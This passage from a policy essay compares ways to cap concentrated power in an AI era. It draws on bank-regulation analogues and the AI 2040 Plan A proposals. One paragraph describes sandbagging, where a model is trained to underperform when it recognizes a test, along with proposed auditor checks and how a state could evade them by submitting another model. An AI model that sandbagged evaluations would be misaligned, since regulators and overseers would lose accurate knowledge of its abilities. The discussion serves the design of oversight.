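Any single measure can fail because technology makes it obsolete, an actor finds a way around it, or somebody rewrites it. Capping several quantities offers some protection, since an actor that gets past one cap still faces the others. How much depends on how drafters combine the caps.

### One cap, an average or separate caps

Suppose drafters choose a limit of 20%. They could apply it to one quantity, such as compute, or to the average of an actor's shares of all six candidates. They could also apply it to each quantity separately, so that an actor breaks the cap by exceeding 20% of any of them.

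| Actor's holdings | Cap on compute alone | Cap on the average | Separate caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of military capability, 5% of everything else | allowed | allowed (19%) | over |
| 25% of compute, 5% of everything else | over | allowed (8%) | over |
| 19% of everything | allowed | allowed (19%) | allowed |

The average in the first row is:

(5 × 5% + 90%) ÷ 6 ≈ 19%

If a 20% cap applied to an actor's average share of six quantities, an actor with 4% of five could own all of the sixth. The composite index of military power also averages shares, so a country's steel can make up for a small army. Averaging makes sense only if a low share of one quantity offsets a high share of another. With power it often doesn't, because an army that can seize a bank is just as dangerous when its commander is poor.

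Drafters who want a single number could average the squares of the shares and take the square root, which gives the largest share more weight. The actor with 90% of military capability then scores 37%. But under a 20% cap on this score, an actor with none of the other five quantities could still hold 49% of one. Cubes or higher powers would bring that 49% closer to 20%, and at 20% the rule would be the same as separate caps.

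Separate caps also have a weakness, shown in the last row. An actor with 19% of everything is probably stronger than one with 25% of compute and little else, since chips need electricity and drones need software. Drafters could address this by also capping the average at a lower level. If no share may exceed 20% and the average may not exceed 10%, an actor with 20% of one quantity can hold 8% of each of the others.

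Separate caps also work better when nobody can count some of the quantities well. If one limit is disputed, an inspector can stop enforcing it for a while and keep enforcing the others. With a single cap on an average of six quantities, a dispute over any one of them puts the whole average in dispute.

### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators have used an average of this kind for over a decade. Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It scores banks on five equally weighted measures: size, links to other financial firms, cross-border business, complexity, and how hard their services, such as payments, would be to replace. A bank's score on each measure is roughly its share of the total for a sample of large banks.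 The Basel Committee (2025) publishes those totals along with each bank's figures.

A bank whose average reaches 1.3% joins the list and must raise more of its funding from shareholders to absorb larger losses. The extra requirement rises in steps. According to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*, the 2025 list had 29 banks, and Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a step, from 1.5% to 2% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, that step adds $5 billion to the capital it must hold.

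The Committee counts no more than 5% for the part on replaceability, however much of the world's payments a bank handles, because it found that this part influenced the results more than it had intended. A bank with 20% on that part and 0.5% on each of the others therefore scores 1.4% instead of 4.4%. A cap on power would need to do the reverse and give more weight to a very high share on one part, because an average already misses actors that are strong in only one area.

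Regulators have measured most of the indicators at the end of the year, and many banks shrink their market activity at about that time, which is known as window-dressing. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tried to estimate how much of it the scoring causes. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group affected by a rule with changes in a similar group over the same dates. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that window-dressing by G-SIBs explained about half of the year-end contractions the research observed, and that banks especially adjusted their derivatives.

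The banks dispute this. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, say the Committee's plan to stop window-dressing lacks robust evidence. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* objects to a similar plan to make banks measure the indicators every day. These groups represent firms that might have to hold more capital. Naylor and his co-authors aren't outsiders either, since they work for central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, but they did have detailed data on individual banks.

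In 2024 the Committee proposed using average values over the whole year instead of year-end values, according to Finadium. An AI company would find window-dressing easier than a bank does. It could pause its own jobs for a night and run customers' work, or lease out a building for the week of the count. A yearly average would defeat this, but it would also hide a burst. Suppose an actor uses 15% of the world's compute for eleven months and 60% for one:

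(11 × 15% + 60%) ÷ 12 = 18.75%

A month at 60% might be enough to break into a rival's networks or train a much better model. Drafters of a cap on power would do better to record the highest daily figure.

### A simple limit beside a complicated one

Banks also have to meet separate limits at the same time. The older kind compares a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, so a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. Large banks could use their own models to estimate the risks. Many entered the 2007–2009 financial crisis with healthy risk-weighted ratios despite borrowing heavily.

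Afterwards the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures. Take a bank with $1 trillion of assets and a risk-weighted requirement of 8.5%, including the usual buffer:

| Average risk weight | Capital needed under the risk-weighted rule | Capital needed under the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.5 billion | $30 billion |
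| 50% | $42.5 billion | $30 billion |

The leverage ratio is the stricter rule when a bank's models make its assets look very safe, and the risk-weighted rule is stricter when the assets are risky and the bank reports them as such. With the leverage ratio alone, banks would have a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones, which count the same and pay more. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) still tracks the two ratios together, and a bank can't use a surplus on one to cover a shortfall on the other.

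A cap on AI could pair a refined measure with a crude one in the same way. An auditor's estimate of the AI labor a company keeps for itself comes close to measuring leverage but is open to dispute. A limit on megawatts is cruder but much easier to check. A company that persuaded its auditors to record too little labor would still run into the limit on electricity.

Pairing two measures works only if they fail for different reasons. Limits on H100-equivalents and on total processing performance would add little to each other, because neither accounts for better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a better pairing. It would combine limits on training operations, which inspectors would check by tracking chips, with legal bans on research that advances toward superintelligence. The bans cover the better methods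 that would let a developer do more within the limits.

### Four ways to slow AI development

Plans to slow AI down involve the same choice between what is easy to check and what matters. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for regulating American companies. The options concern how fast AI improves and would not limit any one actor's share of power, but the project discusses the trade-off in unusual detail.

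| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | Which work is really for outside customers |
| Compute allocation | At least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research that the company publishes | The same, and which details may stay secret |
| Older models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which work counts as AI research |
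| Maximum risk | No more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself |

The compute allocation leaves 5% for making models more capable. It also removes the need to decide whether a given experiment improves safety or capability, which was a problem for Dean and Larsen's plan for auditing compute use. A company that did capability research on its published 25% would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. The AI Futures Project nevertheless assumes in its modeling that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

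A serious drawback of a fixed allocation is that most of the delay would come early, while models are still fairly weak, but the project thinks time matters most later. A risk limit could adjust to this. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design or for withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

But it is hard to tell whether the risk was 1%, because ordinary evidence would never show that an assessor who wrote 1% was wrong if the truth was 3%. The project would give several independent assessors an employee's access and take a weighted average of their estimates. It gets the 1% from an illustration with three leading companies, in which regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If each company ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months.

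The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit if regulators can implement it well, but recommends starting with the simpler rules. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and worries that a government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule applies equally to every company, and a bribe to overlook a breach of it is easier to expose.

Favoritism is an even bigger worry for a cap on power, because the cap is meant to restrain governments too. A government that controlled the assessors could have them rule that its critics had too much leverage and its friends did not. This is a strong reason to accept a worse measure if outsiders can check it.

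### Capping a test score

A measure of what AI models can do falls between compute and judgment. The AI Futures Project suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one scale, preferably with some of the tests kept private. Regulators would mainly use it to see whether the compute allocations were working and to adjust them. The project also mentions a cap tied directly to the index, under which only models below a certain score could help with AI research.

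An index like this can't support a share cap, because a test score isn't a total divided among actors. Drafters would have to set an absolute ceiling or limit how far an actor's best model may score above the next actor's. A limit on the lead would at least adjust automatically as everyone's models improved.

Hiding chips requires somewhere to put them, but an actor can lower its score on a capability test by training its model to underperform when it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate sandbagging. Both checks require access to the model and the company's records, so a state could evade them by keeping its best model secret and submitting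 another one.

### A number, a standard or a trigger

A cap can be a legal standard instead of a number. European Union competition law uses the standard of a dominant position, which EU courts define as the power to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. That is close to what this cap is meant to limit, and a company can't satisfy such a standard just by staying slightly below a numerical threshold.

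Standards take a long time to apply, and applying them often requires measuring something. The US government sued the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1937, and an appeals court found it guilty of monopolization in 1945. The judge, Learned Hand, thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. The court put Alcoa's share at over 90%, but it could have been about 64% or about 33%, depending on whether the court counted recycled metal and the ingots that Alcoa used itself.

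A number can also trigger an investigation, as Jensen's 5% threshold triggers supervision. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, presumes that a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU and a rich enough owner is a "gatekeeper", but lets the company argue otherwise. In February 2024 the European Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing were not gatekeepers, although they had reached the thresholds. In April it decided that Apple's iPadOS was a gatekeeper, although it had not reached them. A purely numerical rule would have produced the opposite of the Commission's decision in all three cases.

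Those inquiries took about five and eight months. In the earlier breakout model, an actor that starts buying 40% of all chips sold goes from 10% to 20% of the world's stock in four months, so an inquiry that opened at 10% would end after the actor had passed the cap. A trigger would therefore have to freeze the actor's purchases and leases during the investigation, and companies would object to this as strongly as to a cap.

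### What AI 2040: Plan A counts

The most detailed plan that combines several limits is AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a scenario that describes what the project thinks governments should do up to 2040. It centers on a deal between the United States and China that doesn't require either side to trust the other.

The plan starts with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the project's writing, explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the visibility of large data centers. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would then move these chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors could inspect the other's. The project calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5% would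 need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

The two countries would also cap AI models' capabilities, and raise the cap at the same rate and the same time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, quotes separate American limits for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents (about 250 times the world's total at the end of 2025).

Plan A divides control partly by making each side vulnerable. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Countries would also hold chips in storage, with 80% belonging to the United States, 8% to China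 and 12% to everyone else. If both sides destroyed each other's data centers, America's compute advantage over China would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. A cap on running chips would not count this reserve.

Forethought's larger objection is that Plan A limits one quantity while others keep growing. Software progress would nearly stop around 2030, but compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Developers would also keep discovering algorithms that the deal forbade them to use. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. On that estimate, a burst would run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add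 chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

### Objections to relying on what is easy to count

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring under Plan A can show whether a state broke a visible promise, but gives the state no reason to keep that promise as its relative power changes. He also argues that the plan would still depend on trust, because each side would have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips and accept the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the bodies that settle disputes.

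*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the scenario gives plenty of detail about making compute visible and almost none about deciding what anyone may do with it. When a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, American regulators want to ban the technique, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic thinks no government would expose its economy to a rival's missiles without knowing how such disputes would be settled. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the project would welcome a better design.

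Both objections apply to a cap on power. With an accurate register of chips, everyone can see who is over the cap, but somebody still has to make the largest actor give some up. However, both critics are objecting to the idea that measurement is enough, and neither proposes a way to settle disputes about power that would work better without knowing who has the chips.

### What more caps cost

Each extra limit brings its own disputes. According to the review of Plan A, the robot limit would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no agreed definition of a robot and no obvious way to split the total between China and the United States. At the scenario's price of about $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth about $16 trillion.

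Plan A would let owners trade those permits. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a member of the project defends trading as about the most libertarian way to regulate. But the permits limit only a country's total, so one rich company could buy most of them. A cap on power would also need to limit how many permits anyone may hold.

False alarms multiply too. Suppose that measurement error gives an honest actor near the limits a 5% chance each year of appearing to exceed any one of them. With six independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

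1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

If regulators acted only when two measures showed a breach, the chance would fall to about 3%. But that rule would again permit the actor with 90% of military capability and 5% of everything else. Regulators could open an inquiry after one apparent breach and impose penalties only if it is confirmed, but inquiries require a delay and a freeze.

How much privacy people lose depends on which quantities drafters add. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less can't contain one. A limit on chips alone can therefore exempt most people's devices for now. A limit on wealth requires inspectors to track gifts between relatives, and a limit on AI labor requires them to see what the AI was doing.

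Plan A shows how far the last of these might go. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, monitors could read what passes through AI data centers. Worldwide, 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve people with a guarantee that the company stored nothing, another 100 million with a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. Full privacy would cover about a millionth of the total. The author who replied says that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Drafters would need to fix that share in the treaty, because a government that could read nearly everything people and companies ask of AI would gain leverage that none of the six caps measures.
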